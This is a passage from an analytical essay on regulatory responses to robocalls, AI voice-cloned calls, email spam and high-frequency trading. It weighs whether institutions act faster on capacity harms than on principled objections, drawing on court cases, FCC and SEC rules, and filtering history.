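| B | It knows the customer but not whether the number is theirs | 3.3% |
| C | It knows only where the call entered its network | 8.3% |
| None | The call arrived without a signature | 58.3% |

### Where the system fails

Most of these calls arrived unsigned partly because the system works only on internet-based networks. If any company along the route uses older equipment, the signature is lost. According to TNS, which analyses calls for telephone companies, 86 percent of the traffic between the largest American carriers was signed in 2024, but the signed share between other companies fell by nearly 25 percent. In its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025*, TransNexus suspected that some companies were deliberately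 sending calls through older links to remove their own names from calls they had signed.

An A grade also covers only the caller's right to use the number, so a fraudster who rents a number legitimately can qualify for one. A careless or dishonest company can also award it to anybody. The FCC cites evidence that the ten companies producing the most robocalls had given an A to 89.4 percent of the calls they originated. This is partly because companies that originate calls earn more when they carry more of them. In February 2026 TNS reported less confidence in A grades and pointed to SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards and can make bulk calls look like ordinary mobile ones.

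The number of offending companies seems small. ZipDX, a conferencing company that traces robocalls, told the FCC that 45 carriers accounted for 90 percent of the problem calls it had analysed. The FCC's robocall database lists nearly 11,000 companies. If ZipDX is right, the FCC could do more by removing a few dozen companies than by improving the signatures of the rest.

In May 2026 the FCC proposed requiring telephone companies to collect and check ownership, financial and address records from any company whose calls they accept. The FCC expected this to make it more expensive for dishonest providers to look legitimate. The existing rule requires a company to take reasonable steps against suppliers that send it "a high volume of illegal traffic". The proposal would extend that rule to every illegal call. The FCC had already issued proposals in October 2025 on showing verified caller names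 and in April 2026 on checking customers' identities. None of the three proposals was binding when the FCC issued it.

The figures after 2021 do not show a clear fall in robocalls. Signed robocalls stayed mostly level over the six months covered by TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, but that count leaves out unsigned calls, so it can't show whether the total rose or fell. Complaint numbers wouldn't show this either, because people may stop reporting. In May 2026, nearly five years after the duty to sign calls was due to take effect, the FCC wrote that many "bad actor providers" remained.

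### Cloned voices and the ruling of February 2024

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice told them to skip the state's presidential primary and "save your vote". Reuters reported the calls on 22 January. According to the law firm Cooley (2024), the FCC sent a cease-and-desist letter to the company that originated the calls, and its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, announced a plan to make such calls illegal about a week before the final ruling.

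The FCC adopted *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) on 2 February. It took effect when it was released on 8 February, 17 days after the Reuters report. It is a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of how an agency reads existing law. The 1991 Act restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", and the FCC concluded that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words.

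In a press release (2024), the FCC announced that it had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. But *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, pointed out that such calls remain legal under the same restrictions as other recorded calls. A caller needs the recipient's consent and must identify the business or person responsible, and a sales call must offer a way to refuse further calls.

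The objection was principled, because even one fake call that keeps one person from voting is a wrong. Overload played no part in the response, which came faster than almost any other in this history. Taken alone, this case is strong evidence against the claim that institutions act on capacity harms before principled objections.

The dates weaken the case that the New Hampshire election calls prompted the FCC to act on voice cloning, because most of the work was done before the calls. In a notice of inquiry on 16 November 2023, the FCC wrote that voice cloning appeared to fall within the existing restriction. On 16 January 2024, 26 state attorneys general urged it to confirm this. The first press reports of the calls came six days later. No commenter opposed the FCC's reading, and a federal appeals court had described an artificial voice in similar terms in 2023. The calls probably determined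 when the FCC acted, but the words of the 1991 Act allowed it to act without new legislation or a new rule.

The FCC moved more slowly where the statute had no such wording. In August 2024 it issued a notice under the same title (2024) that proposed a definition of AI-generated calls and new disclosure duties, which had to go through the ordinary process of proposal and public comment. The statute could also fail to cover newer machines. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that equipment counts as an autodialler only if it uses a random or sequential number generator, which left out many systems that dial from stored lists.

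Barrington (2025), in *Generative AI is Neither Too Unprecedented Nor Too New to Regulate*, cites the FCC's 2024 "ban" as proof that targeted, binding rules on AI can be effective. The "ban" is better evidence that a broadly worded old law can quickly cover a new technology. Congress chose that law's wording in 1991 mainly to protect privacy in the home, so the FCC's fast response rested on an earlier principled objection.

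The ruling is also less secure than the statute. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal trial judges need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 Act when people sue under it. A judge could now decide that a cloned voice is not "artificial", although the plain meaning of the word makes that unlikely.

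## Email spam, from Usenet to CAN-SPAM and after

On 12 April 1994 two American lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised on Usenet, a network of public discussion groups older than the web. Their message, "Green Card Lottery – Final One?", offered to enter people in a government draw for US residence permits for a fee. They used a short program to post it to more than 5,500 groups, regardless of their subjects. In *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet*, Coyne (2026) calls it the internet's first major spam event.

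Usenet's users objected on principle. According to *Spam*, a Columbia Journalism Review piece on a book by the media historian Finn Brunton, the message felt to them like a home invasion. They thought of Usenet as a community, and the lawyers, Canter and Siegel, had ignored its norms. The two replied that Usenet was only a network and that they had a right to free speech.

In this episode, the objectors caused the overload. In *You Have 9,870 Unread Messages*, a podcast interview from Issues in Science and Technology, Coyne recounts that users sent so many complaints that they repeatedly crashed the mail servers of the lawyers' internet provider. Within days somebody had written a "cancelbot", a program that found the lawyers' messages and deleted them. Its author had no authority over Usenet, so this was not a binding act.

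People had first objected to spam as an intrusion, but the volunteers who went on deleting it for years came to define it by volume. Lewis (1998), in *Current Spam thresholds and guidelines*, equated spam with "excessive multi-posting", meaning too many separate copies of a message. The rule depended on how often people posted, not on what they said. Brad Templeton, a veteran of the early internet, defended the same approach for email in a remark that Paloque-Bergès (2010) quotes in *Proto-Spam*. He argued that personally written mail "can never mathematically be a problem", however annoying it is.

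### Salience, quantity and the price of a message

In Coyne's summary of Brunton's *Spam: A Shadow History of the Internet* (2013), spam violates *salience* because it uses a space for something other than what its users came for. It also violates *quantity* because senders produce so much that they push technical systems towards the limits of their capacity. The salience complaint is a principled objection, since it applies even to a single off-topic advertisement, while the quantity complaint concerns a capacity harm.

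Brunton gives more weight to salience, at least as Carrigan (2016) reads him in *spammers as the avant-garde of digital capitalism*. Spammers exploit people's attention, and a bigger mail server does not give them more time to read.

Even the technical limits are harder to escape than they seem, because if sending costs almost nothing, senders have a reason to fill any capacity that operators add. In a passage quoted in the law journal Jotwell, Brunton suggests that, from a perverse point of view, spam is the internet's infrastructure "used maximally and most efficiently". Spam is still a capacity harm by the test of whether the complaint would disappear in a large enough system, but building that system may not be possible in practice.

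The cost of sending messages normally limits advertising. A sender breaks even when the fraction of recipients who buy equals the cost per message divided by the earnings per sale. Suppose a sale earns $20. A letter that costs 50 cents to print and post pays for itself only if one recipient in 40 buys, so a firm that posts letters to uninterested strangers soon loses money. An email that costs a fiftieth of a cent pays for itself if one recipient in 100,000 buys, so the sender can keep sending even if everyone else ignores it.

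If a million recipients each take two seconds to delete the message, they lose about 556 hours in total. None of that loss falls on the sender, who has spent $200. In 2004 Bill Gates of Microsoft proposed charging postage for email. Postage would have been a *friction*, meaning a cost or obstacle that limits how often people use a service. At one cent a message, the sender in this example would need one buyer in 2,000. Coyne writes that the idea failed because most people by then believed that the internet's democratic promise depended on free access.

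### Two lawsuits over unwanted email

Before Congress passed any law on spam, internet providers sued under the much older law of *trespass to chattels*, which covers interference with someone else's movable property. A landowner can win against a trespasser who did no damage, but the owner of a movable object has to show some harm. The defendant must have taken the object, impaired its condition, quality or value, deprived the owner of its use for a substantial time, or harmed a person or thing in which the owner has a legal interest.

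CompuServe was one of the largest American online services, with about five million users. Cyber Promotions, run by Sanford Wallace, sent advertisements to hundreds of thousands of addresses at a time. CompuServe told Wallace to stop in about October 1995, but the volume grew. When CompuServe installed filters, Cyber Promotions falsified the origin of its messages to get past them. A court issued a temporary order against Cyber Promotions on 24 October 1996, and Judge James Graham of the United States District Court for the Southern District of Ohio extended it in *CompuServe Incorporated vs. Cyber Promotions, Inc* (1997).

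Cyber Promotions argued that it had neither taken CompuServe's computers nor damaged them. Graham replied that the computers were valuable to CompuServe only because they could serve subscribers. Bulk mail used disk space and processing power that subscribers could not then use, so it reduced the equipment's value without physically damaging it. False return addresses made this worse because CompuServe's machines had to store undeliverable messages and try to return them to addresses that did not exist.

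The evidence that mass mailings strained CompuServe's equipment was thin. A company software developer swore that they placed "a tremendous burden" on it, and Judge Graham accepted this without a measured slowdown. The evidence of annoyance was more precise. Subscribers sent about 9,970 complaints about junk email in November 1996, up from about 200 the previous year, and roughly 50 a day named Cyber Promotions. Many subscribers closed their accounts. Because they paid by the minute, they were paying to read and delete other people's advertising, as fax owners had paid for paper. Graham counted the lost goodwill as a further injury.

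He also dismissed the company's free-speech defence. High volumes of junk mail slowed the network for everyone, he wrote, so ruling for the spammers would put email at risk as a way to communicate.

Other courts adopted the same theory. America Online sued advertisers it accused of sending more than 60 million messages in ten months and more than 92 million in seven. In 2000 a court extended the theory to Bidder's Edge, whose software consulted the auction site eBay about 100,000 times a day. That was at most 2 percent of eBay's requests, but the judge ruled against Bidder's Edge because he feared that eBay's system would fail if others copied the practice.

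In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California considered the theory in a case with no overload. Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails criticising the company's employment practices to as many as 35,000 employees over 21 months. He removed anyone who asked from his mailing list. Intel tried to block the messages, but he evaded the blocks by sending from different computers. In March 1998 Intel demanded that he stop, but he sent another email in September.

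Two lower courts sided with Intel and ordered Hamidi to stop. The state Supreme Court reversed them on 30 June 2003, by a 4–3 vote according to the legal commentator Samson. Intel had offered no evidence that the messages slowed or damaged its computers. Its employees lost time reading and discussing them, but the majority compared this to the distress of reading an unpleasant letter, which does not injure the mailbox. Intel also could not count the hours its staff spent blocking the messages, because otherwise any owner could create an injury by trying to prevent one.

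Hamidi sent at most 210,000 messages, or 10,000 a month, while the smaller of the two America Online campaigns sent about six million a month. The court relied on this difference and said its ruling did not affect providers' remedies against spam. Intel objected to what the messages said, whereas CompuServe's customers objected that spam had made their email service slower and more expensive to use.

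The comparison supports the claim that institutions respond more readily to capacity harms. Both owners told the sender to stop, both senders got round the blocks, and only the owner whose equipment was under strain finally won. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Wallace was selling advertising and Hamidi was criticising an employer, which judges are more reluctant to prevent. The California judges also doubted whether CompuServe's lost goodwill should have counted as an injury to its computers.

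The result also depended on the kind of property involved. The law professor Richard Epstein urged the California court to treat a server like land, so that any unauthorised contact would be a trespass. If the court had agreed, Intel could have won on its objection alone. Another law professor, Mark Lemley, answered that internet users would then need permission from the owner of every server their messages might cross. The court declined to extend the law in this way.

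### State laws and the CAN-SPAM Act

By 2003, according to Coyne, 36 states had passed laws against spam. Twenty-two required a label such as "ADV" in the subject line, which would have let recipients filter out advertisements automatically. Twenty-six let recipients sue. California and Delaware went furthest by banning unsolicited commercial email unless the recipient had agreed to it first. Congress considered milder bills in 2001 but did not pass them. They would mostly have required senders to be open about who they were and to obey providers' terms of use. The Direct Marketing Association warned that heavy regulation could "strangle electronic commerce at birth".

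Congress finally passed the *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003* (Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing) in December 2003. Its findings begin with the volume of unsolicited commercial email, which made up over half of all email, up from an estimated 7 percent in 2001. If the amount of other mail had stayed constant, spam would have grown more than thirteenfold in about two years. Congress also found that providers, businesses and schools could handle only "a finite volume of mail" without buying more equipment, and that wanted messages could get lost among the unwanted ones.

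CAN-SPAM does not limit how many messages a commercial sender may send or how many people it may send them to. The sender must give accurate routing information and an honest subject line, identify the message as an advertisement, include a postal address, and offer a working way to refuse further messages. After a refusal, the sender has ten business days to stop. The Act also prohibits collecting addresses automatically from websites that forbid it, or generating them by guessing, when the resulting messages break its other rules.

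CAN-SPAM's opt-out rule works one sender at a time, like the company do-not-call lists that had failed in the 1990s. Congress endorsed the national do-not-call list in September 2003, but less than three months later it chose the older design for email. It also asked the FTC to plan a national do-not-email list. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Spam*, the FTC reported in June 2004 that such a list could increase spam. A list of working addresses would be valuable to any spammer willing to ignore the law.

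Recipients cannot sue under the Act. The FTC and some other federal agencies can enforce it, state attorneys general can seek up to $250 a message, and internet providers can seek up to $100 a message for false routing information and $25 for most other violations. Congress capped the basic award at $2 million for states and $1 million for providers, except in cases of false routing information. Judges can triple the basic award for wilful violations. Ten thousand unlawful emails with accurate routing information could therefore cost the sender $250,000 in a provider's lawsuit, compared with $5 million for the same number of unlawful faxes under the 1991 Act.

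The Act also contains a *preemption* clause, which overrode state laws written specifically for commercial email, except those against falsehood and deception. This ended the opt-in rules in California and Delaware. General state law on trespass and contract stayed in force, so lawsuits like CompuServe's were still possible. Senator Ron Wyden, a sponsor, argued that email did not respect "or even recognize" state borders, and Congress found that an honest business often could not tell which state's law applied to an address. The legal scholar Roger Allan Ford, whom Coyne quotes, thought legislators mainly wanted to spare legitimate advertisers this inconsistency, and that preemption ended the states' experiments before anyone could learn which of them worked.

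### The European rule of 2002

The European Union adopted an opt-in rule on 12 July 2002, about 17 months before CAN-SPAM, in its directive on privacy and electronic communications (available on EUR-Lex). Under the directive, businesses may send marketing emails, faxes or automated calls only to individuals who have agreed in advance. The main exception is that a company that obtained a customer's email address while making a sale may use it to advertise its own similar products, provided that the customer can easily refuse each time.

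The directive and the Act give their reasons in the text, so it is possible to sort them.

| Reason | Kind of complaint | EU directive, 2002 | CAN-SPAM Act, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion on privacy | Principled | Yes, and listed first | Not among the findings |
| Cost or burden to recipients | Principled, but heavier with volume | Yes | Yes |
| Load on networks or providers | Capacity | Yes, "in some cases" | Yes, prominently |
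| Deceptive messages | Principled | A ban on hidden senders, to help enforcement | Yes, prominently |
| Vulgar or pornographic content | Principled | Not among the reasons for opt-in | Yes |
| One rule for the whole market | Neither | Yes | Yes |

On this evidence, the legislature that put privacy first acted earlier and wrote a stricter rule than the one that stressed overload, which is the reverse of what the claim would predict. European legislators also had less overload to respond to. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2004)28* (2004) reprints a paper in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, estimated that spam was 7 percent of global email in 2001 and over half by 2004. The Commission credited the EU with having "anticipated this danger".

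There are two reasons not to make too much of the dates. A directive binds governments, which had until 31 October 2003 to write this one into national law, so individual senders may have had to obey the European rule only a few months before the American one. The directive also built on data-protection law from 1995, so its drafters did not have to argue for privacy from scratch. An earlier statute helped American regulators in the same way when they ruled on cloned voices.

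Volume still influenced the European rule indirectly, through price. The directive lets governments keep an opt-out system for live sales calls because these cost the caller more and cost the recipient nothing. Congress had made a similar distinction between live and recorded calls in 1991, and both laws were stricter on practices that machines had made cheap.

### Did the Act legitimise spam?

Coyne argues that the Act did more for advertisers than for the public. She writes that Congress gave spam a legitimacy it had lacked by making unsolicited advertising lawful as long as it followed a few rules, and the campaign against spam dispersed. She particularly blames the opt-out rule, which relies on consumers to make unwanted messages unprofitable by ignoring them or unsubscribing. That does not work when messages cost nothing to send. Her history is also a warning about the current dispute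 over preempting state AI laws.

Her main evidence that the Act failed is a count by the technology company MX Logic, which found that 97 percent of spam still broke the rules in 2004. America Online saw a 10 percent rise in spam from overseas. Congress gave the FTC no extra money or staff to enforce the Act. Spam still makes up nearly half of all email, about 160 billion messages a day.

Defenders of the Act defined the problem differently. In the Congressional Research Service's account of the debate, they argued that fraudulent email irritated consumers most and that penalties for fraud would reduce it. Opponents answered that people objected to unsolicited advertising whether or not it was honest, and might now get more of it. Under the defenders' definition, the 97 percent describes criminals whom the FTC had yet to catch, but under the opponents' it leaves out the harm that the Act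 permitted.

The best case for the Act is in an early assessment that the law firm Steptoe posted online. It reported that legitimate marketers had adopted the practices the Act required, that the FTC, the Department of Justice, state attorneys general and internet providers had brought more than 50 cases, and that spam volume was beginning to level off, with less of it reaching inboxes. The last two points are weak evidence for the Act, because filters were improving over the same years and would also have kept spam out of inboxes. Fifty cases is also a small number beside billions of messages. The improvement in marketers' conduct is more convincing, since honest firms had a clear rule to follow and a reputation to protect.

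MX Logic's figure also weakens Coyne's argument somewhat. If 97 percent of spam was already illegal, the Act had legitimised only the remaining 3 percent, and the people sending the illegal spam would probably not have obeyed an opt-in law either. European governments faced the same senders, many of whom hid their identity or worked abroad. Coyne accepts that spammers are hard to trace and that the states would probably not have found a complete solution.

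Her case is stronger on enforcement and on what the Act prevented. Under an opt-in rule, recipients would have had to prove only that they had not agreed to receive a message, not that it was deceptive. A right to sue would have added thousands of enforcers at no cost to the FTC, as it had for junk faxes. Nobody knows whether these measures would have reduced spam much, because Congress ended the state experiments that could have shown it.

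### Blocklists, filters and who controls them

Mail operators acted against spam before legislators did. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, trace the history of spam filtering as one of four cases in which software was supposed to act on users' behalf. When bulk mail became an operational problem in the mid-1990s, administrators wrote simple filters that looked for particular words. Volunteers then built Spamhaus, SpamCop and other shared blocklists of internet addresses that had sent spam. A mail server checked the address of each computer that tried to deliver a message and could refuse the message if the address was listed.

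Spammers could change addresses, so filters also had to judge the messages themselves. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham popularised a statistical method, *Bayesian filtering*, which learns from mail that people have already sorted. Suppose a word appears in 38 of 1,000 spam messages and 2 of 1,000 legitimate ones. A message containing it is then spam with a probability of 38/40, or 0.95, if the two kinds of mail are equally common. The filter does this for many words and combines the results. For three words with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, treated as independent, the combined probability is

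*abc* / (*abc* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)).

With values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, the result is about 0.98, and the filter rejects the message. The sender can defeat the filter by adding three harmless words that each have a probability of 0.10, which lowers the result to about 0.06.

Spammers padded their messages with scraps of literature on a huge scale to get past filters. Brunton's conference paper *An Infinite Continuum of Spewage* (2010) concludes that Graham's filter both succeeded and failed, because it destroyed spam as it then existed, but spam changed to fit the gaps the filter left. Operators had reduced a nuisance, but the senders who remained were more dangerous. An extract from Brunton's later book, *Spam*, describes how the old sales pitches gave way to messages that stole identities and credit card details or infected the recipient's computer.

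From the mid-2000s criminals sent spam through networks of hijacked home computers, and blocklists became hard to keep current. Filtering came to rely on programs trained on mail from very large numbers of users, which only the biggest providers had. Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo came to handle a large share of the world's email, so in practice their decisions set the rules for everyone else. New technical standards let providers check whether a computer had permission to send mail for an organisation. Signed caller ID later provided a similar check for telephone numbers.

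Since February 2024 Google has gone further, requiring anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts to authenticate them, include a one-click way to unsubscribe from marketing messages, and keep the share that recipients report as spam below 0.3 percent. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time. These rules are private but binding, because a sender who breaks them may not reach the inbox. Unlike the law Congress passed, they base the strictest duties on the number of messages sent, and a sender can break them by drawing too many spam reports.

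The providers' record fits the claim about capacity better than the legislators'. Providers were filtering mail years before Congress passed a law, and CompuServe obtained a court order about a year after telling Wallace to stop. But their speed may have had less to do with the kind of harm than with who suffered it. A provider pays for its own servers, loses money when customers leave, and can change its filters without anyone's consent. It would have had a commercial reason to block unwanted mail even with plenty of spare capacity.

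Filtering has also drawn principled objections. Early blocklists sometimes listed a whole range of addresses, cutting off an entire region or provider along with the spammers, which critics called "digital redlining". Critics could at least argue about these listings in public, because the criteria were fairly open and a sender could ask for removal. Gamba and colleagues find that this openness has largely disappeared. Today's filters are proprietary, and senders do not learn why a message failed. The main industry forum, the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group, restricts its membership and does not publish its proceedings.

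Over the same period, much less spam reached people's inboxes. Gamba and colleagues conclude that individual users' experience improved while their collective power to challenge the rules declined, but they do not claim that this trade-off was necessary. Filters trained on huge amounts of private data worked better, and it remains unsettled whether providers could have achieved that accuracy while still being accountable to outsiders.

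The burden falls mostly on small and independent senders. If a society runs its own mail server, its newsletter may stop reaching members who asked for it, and the society may never learn why. Its complaint is about fairness and would stand no matter how much capacity Gmail had. The CAN-SPAM Act does not help it, because Congress expressly left alone providers' policies on refusing mail.

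## High-frequency trading, fairness and market stability, 2009 to 2016

Email providers lost money to spammers and had every reason to keep them out. High-frequency traders, who use algorithms to buy and sell securities automatically and at high speed, sent stock exchanges a huge number of messages, but they also brought in trading volume and fees, so the exchanges had reason to welcome them. Marti, Lawrence and Steele report in *Constructing Envelopes* that small start-ups began trading this way around 2000, when people still placed orders by hand on crowded trading floors. By 2009 high-frequency trading made up more than 60 percent of transactions on US stock markets.

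Critics complained that fast traders had an unfair advantage over ordinary investors and that automated trading could make the market stop functioning. The first complaint became a national issue in July 2009 and the second in May 2010. Both went mainly to the same regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so its responses are easier to compare than those in the earlier cases.

### Order books and flash orders

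An exchange keeps an *order book*, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. In an example from the SEC's *Elimination of Flash Order Exception From Rule 602 of Regulation NMS* (2009), the highest price anyone will pay for a share is $20.10 and the lowest anyone will accept is $20.15. A buyer can pay $20.15 to trade immediately, or offer $20.10 and wait for a seller. Each new order, change or cancellation is a message to the exchange. A trading program may send many messages for every trade it makes, because it adjusts its offers whenever prices move elsewhere.

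American shares trade on several competing exchanges, and a public data feed combines the best prices from all of them. An exchange that has no seller at the best price must normally send a buyer's order to an exchange that does. In 2009 some exchanges first showed such orders to their own members, a practice known as flashing:

1. An investor's order to buy at $20.15 reached an exchange that had no seller at that price.
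2. The exchange showed the order on its own data feed but not on the public one. Nasdaq and its rival BATS did this for 25 milliseconds.
3. A trader who saw the flash could sell to the investor at $20.15.
4. If nobody responded in time, the exchange sent the order to a competitor that was publicly offering the best price.

Flash orders were legal because of a 1978 exception for traders on exchange floors, whose offers often lapsed before anyone could record them. Some exchanges sent the flashes to anyone who asked for the data, but only firms with computers that could reply within a fraction of a second could use them.

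The SEC worried that flash orders could create a "two-tiered market" in which some traders saw prices that the public could not. It also worried that traders would have less reason to post prices if a seller who had publicly offered shares at $20.15 on another exchange could lose the sale to someone who had posted nothing. Defenders replied that flash orders attracted sellers who preferred not to show their prices and spared investors the fee for trading on another exchange.

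The complaint about unequal information is a principled objection because it applies even to a single flashed order, and faster exchange computers would not resolve it. The worry that flashed orders discourage people from posting public prices depends more on volume, since a few such orders would hardly discourage anyone.

### The proposed ban that never took effect

Two New Jersey brokers, Sal Arnuk and Joseph Saluzzi, criticised high-frequency trading in a media release in 2005, but hardly anyone noticed. The public controversy began after the FBI arrested Sergey Aleynikov, a former Goldman Sachs programmer, on 3 July 2009 for stealing the firm's trading code. Later that month, the New York Times put high-frequency trading on its front page. Within hours, Senator Charles Schumer of New York had written to the SEC, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Schumer Calls for Curbs on High-Speed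 Trading* (2009).

In a letter of 24 July 2009, Senator Schumer objected that some insiders could see orders before the rest of the market and profit "at the expense of other investors". The Washington Examiner's *Schumer wants to curb traders' flash orders* (2009) reported that he threatened to seek a law if the SEC did not act. On 4 August he announced that SEC chairwoman Mary Schapiro had assured him that the agency would ban flash orders. She planned to do so as part of a wider look at high-frequency trading, according to Hamilton (2009), *SEC Chair Tells Senator Schumer that Commission Will Ban Flash Trading*.

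Two days later Nasdaq and BATS said they would stop flashing orders from 1 September. An analyst in Marketplace's *Wall St. preemptively halts flash orders* (2009) suggested that they had offered the service only reluctantly, to stop a smaller competitor, Direct Edge, from taking their business. BATS said it might bring flash orders back in some form if the SEC did not ban them. Direct Edge (2009) dropped a planned new flash order but kept the programme it had run for three years. It argued that its customers got better prices and could choose whether to take part.

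The objection to flash orders had less force in Europe. According to The TRADE's *Nasdaq MTF will not drop BLNK despite 'flash' controversy*, Nasdaq's European exchange kept a similar order type. The exchange said that Europe had no combined public price feed, so no traders were seeing prices that an official feed left out. Marti and colleagues write that European regulators design market rules mainly for large investors, whereas Americans have expected fairness for small investors since the 1930s.

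On 17 September 2009 the SEC voted to propose a ban on marketable flash orders, as it explained in *Banning Marketable Flash Orders* (2009). Of the 93 people and firms that commented, 67 supported the ban, 12 opposed it outright and nine opposed it for options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price. Options exchanges could charge outsiders much higher fees than stock exchanges could, so flashing an order saved customers more on options trades. In July 2010 the SEC reopened the discussion for options only, in *Elimination of Flash Order Exception From Rule 602 of Regulation NMS* (2010).

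The SEC never adopted the ban. The last dated entries in the public file on the proposal are for meetings in December 2010. In a February 2011 order about one of Direct Edge's exchanges, the SEC still described the ban as a proposal. The exception for flash orders was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026, in the section *Dissemination of quotations in NMS securities*.

Direct Edge nevertheless stopped flashing orders on 28 February 2011. It had asked to turn its flash into a 10-millisecond auction, but ten days earlier, in its February order, the SEC had begun proceedings that could have ended in refusal. Themis Trading's *Flash Dead. Don’t Let The Door Hit You in the…* (2011), a blog post from Arnuk and Saluzzi's firm, suggested that Direct Edge's owners might also have wanted to avoid trouble during a merger.

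Nasdaq and BATS therefore stopped flashing orders 39 days after Schumer's letter. No binding act required this, and they were free to resume. It was still a real and fast response to a fairness complaint, but it depended on the threat of a rule, and the SEC probably felt less need for the rule once most of the practice had ended.

### The flash crash and the 35-day rule

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US stock markets fell more than 9 percent in under 13 minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Journalists called it the flash crash, although it had nothing to do with flash orders.

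That September, staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published their final findings, which concluded that one firm had set off the fall while trying to protect itself against a drop in the value of shares it held. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the firm used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The algorithm sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

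That instruction made the algorithm sell faster as trading volume rose. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, it would sell 1,800 in the next. If alarm then pushed the volume to 60,000, it would sell 5,400, even if the price was collapsing. In its history of the episode, the SEC Historical Society says that high-frequency traders followed the trend and withdrew their offers as prices fell.

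The sale was not the only cause. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote that bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day and that buyers were already scarce when the firm began to sell contracts worth over $4 billion.

The fall spread from futures to shares, and some shares ran out of real buyers. Exchanges matched sellers with *stub quotes*, placeholder offers to buy for as little as one cent, which dealers posted only because rules required them to quote a price. Financial Advisor, an investment magazine, reported that the New York Stock Exchange had triggered about 100,000 brief trading curbs. Other exchanges kept trading, and late data further confused the automated firms. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Approves, Extends New Circuit Breakers* (2010).

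Twelve days after the crash, staff at the two regulators published the *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Schapiro had called in the heads of the exchanges, who proposed a rule with FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. The SEC (2010) approved it on 10 June, 35 days after the crash, and exchanges could apply it from the next day. If the price of a share in the S&P 500 index moved 10 percent within five minutes, every exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes so that buyers and sellers could return. The rule was binding, though it began as a six-month trial. In September the SEC extended it to about 1,000 of the largest companies and to some funds.

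This response is among the fastest in any of the cases, but the kind of harm is debatable. The crash fits the definition of a capacity harm because it stopped an exchange system from doing its job. More computing power would have shortened the data delays, but the main shortage was of buyers. If a market's capacity is how much people are ready to buy, a large enough market would have absorbed the sale, so the crash passes the test of system size. But it also threatened investors with serious losses, which makes it a safety harm as well.

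Several other things made the rule easy to pass. The exchanges asked for it, whereas some of them had fought the flash-order ban. It was a small burden on them because it applied only in rare moments. The SEC was also extending an idea it already used. It had adopted market-wide circuit breakers in October 1988, a year after the 1987 crash, but the fall in May 2010 was not broad enough to trigger them. A former trading executive told Financial Advisor that the exchanges' inconsistent rules on pauses had been a known problem but "no one confronted it". The response therefore took longer than 35 days if counted from when somebody first noticed the problem, though it isn't clear how much longer.

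### Later stability rules, Knight Capital and Regulation SCI

In November 2010 the SEC adopted the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to check customers' electronic orders for obvious errors and excessive financial risk before the orders reach an exchange. The SEC had proposed the rule in January, nearly four months before the crash, so the crash at most hastened it. Financial Planning's *Repercussions and Lessons* nevertheless lists it among the measures that followed the crash. A ban on stub quotes, also introduced in November, was a direct response to the crash.

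On 31 May 2012 the SEC replaced the pauses with price bands, which prevent trades at extreme prices. According to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012), the band for the most heavily traded shares runs from 5 percent below to 5 percent above the average price of the previous five minutes, and for most others the limit is 10 percent either way. If trading can't take place inside the band for more than 15 seconds, the exchanges pause it for five minutes. The SEC also lowered the first threshold for halting the whole market from a 10 percent fall to 7 percent. Exchanges phased in the bands during 2013 and 2014, so this better-designed rule reached the market three years or more after the crash.

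On 1 August 2012, two months after the SEC approved the bands, the large American broker Knight Capital lost roughly $460 million in about 45 minutes, which ruined the firm. It had installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers, and old code on the eighth sent out millions of unintended orders. The Market Access Rule was already in force, and in October 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it.

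In November 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), which requires exchanges, clearing houses and large private trading platforms to have systems with enough capacity and security, test them, and report failures. It comes closer than any other American rule from this period to a law about capacity alone. It followed Knight's loss by 27 months and also drew on other breakdowns, including Nasdaq's mishandling of Facebook's first day of trading in May 2012, but it does not apply to brokers and so would not have covered Knight.

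### Message overload and what it cost

In early 2012 Schapiro turned to a plainer capacity problem. Trading algorithms were sending huge numbers of orders and immediately cancelling and replacing them, and she worried that this put too much pressure on the exchanges' technology. According to Finextra's *Direct Edge and Nasdaq bid to curb HFT messaging with fines*, she raised the possibility of charging traders who cancelled too many orders. Within about a month Nasdaq and Direct Edge announced their own charges.

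Both used a ratio of messages to trades. A firm that sent 3 million messages and made 24,000 trades in a day would have a ratio of 125 to 1. Direct Edge's limit was 100 to 1. If a firm exceeded it, Direct Edge cut its rebate, the small payment that exchanges make to traders whose posted offers others accept, by $0.0001 a share. If the trades averaged 200 shares and all of them earned the rebate, the firm in this example would lose $480 that day on 4.8 million shares. To avoid this it would have to send 600,000 fewer messages, so the charge came to 80 cents for every thousand messages above the limit. A firm that earned more than that from the extra messages would keep sending them and accept the smaller rebate.

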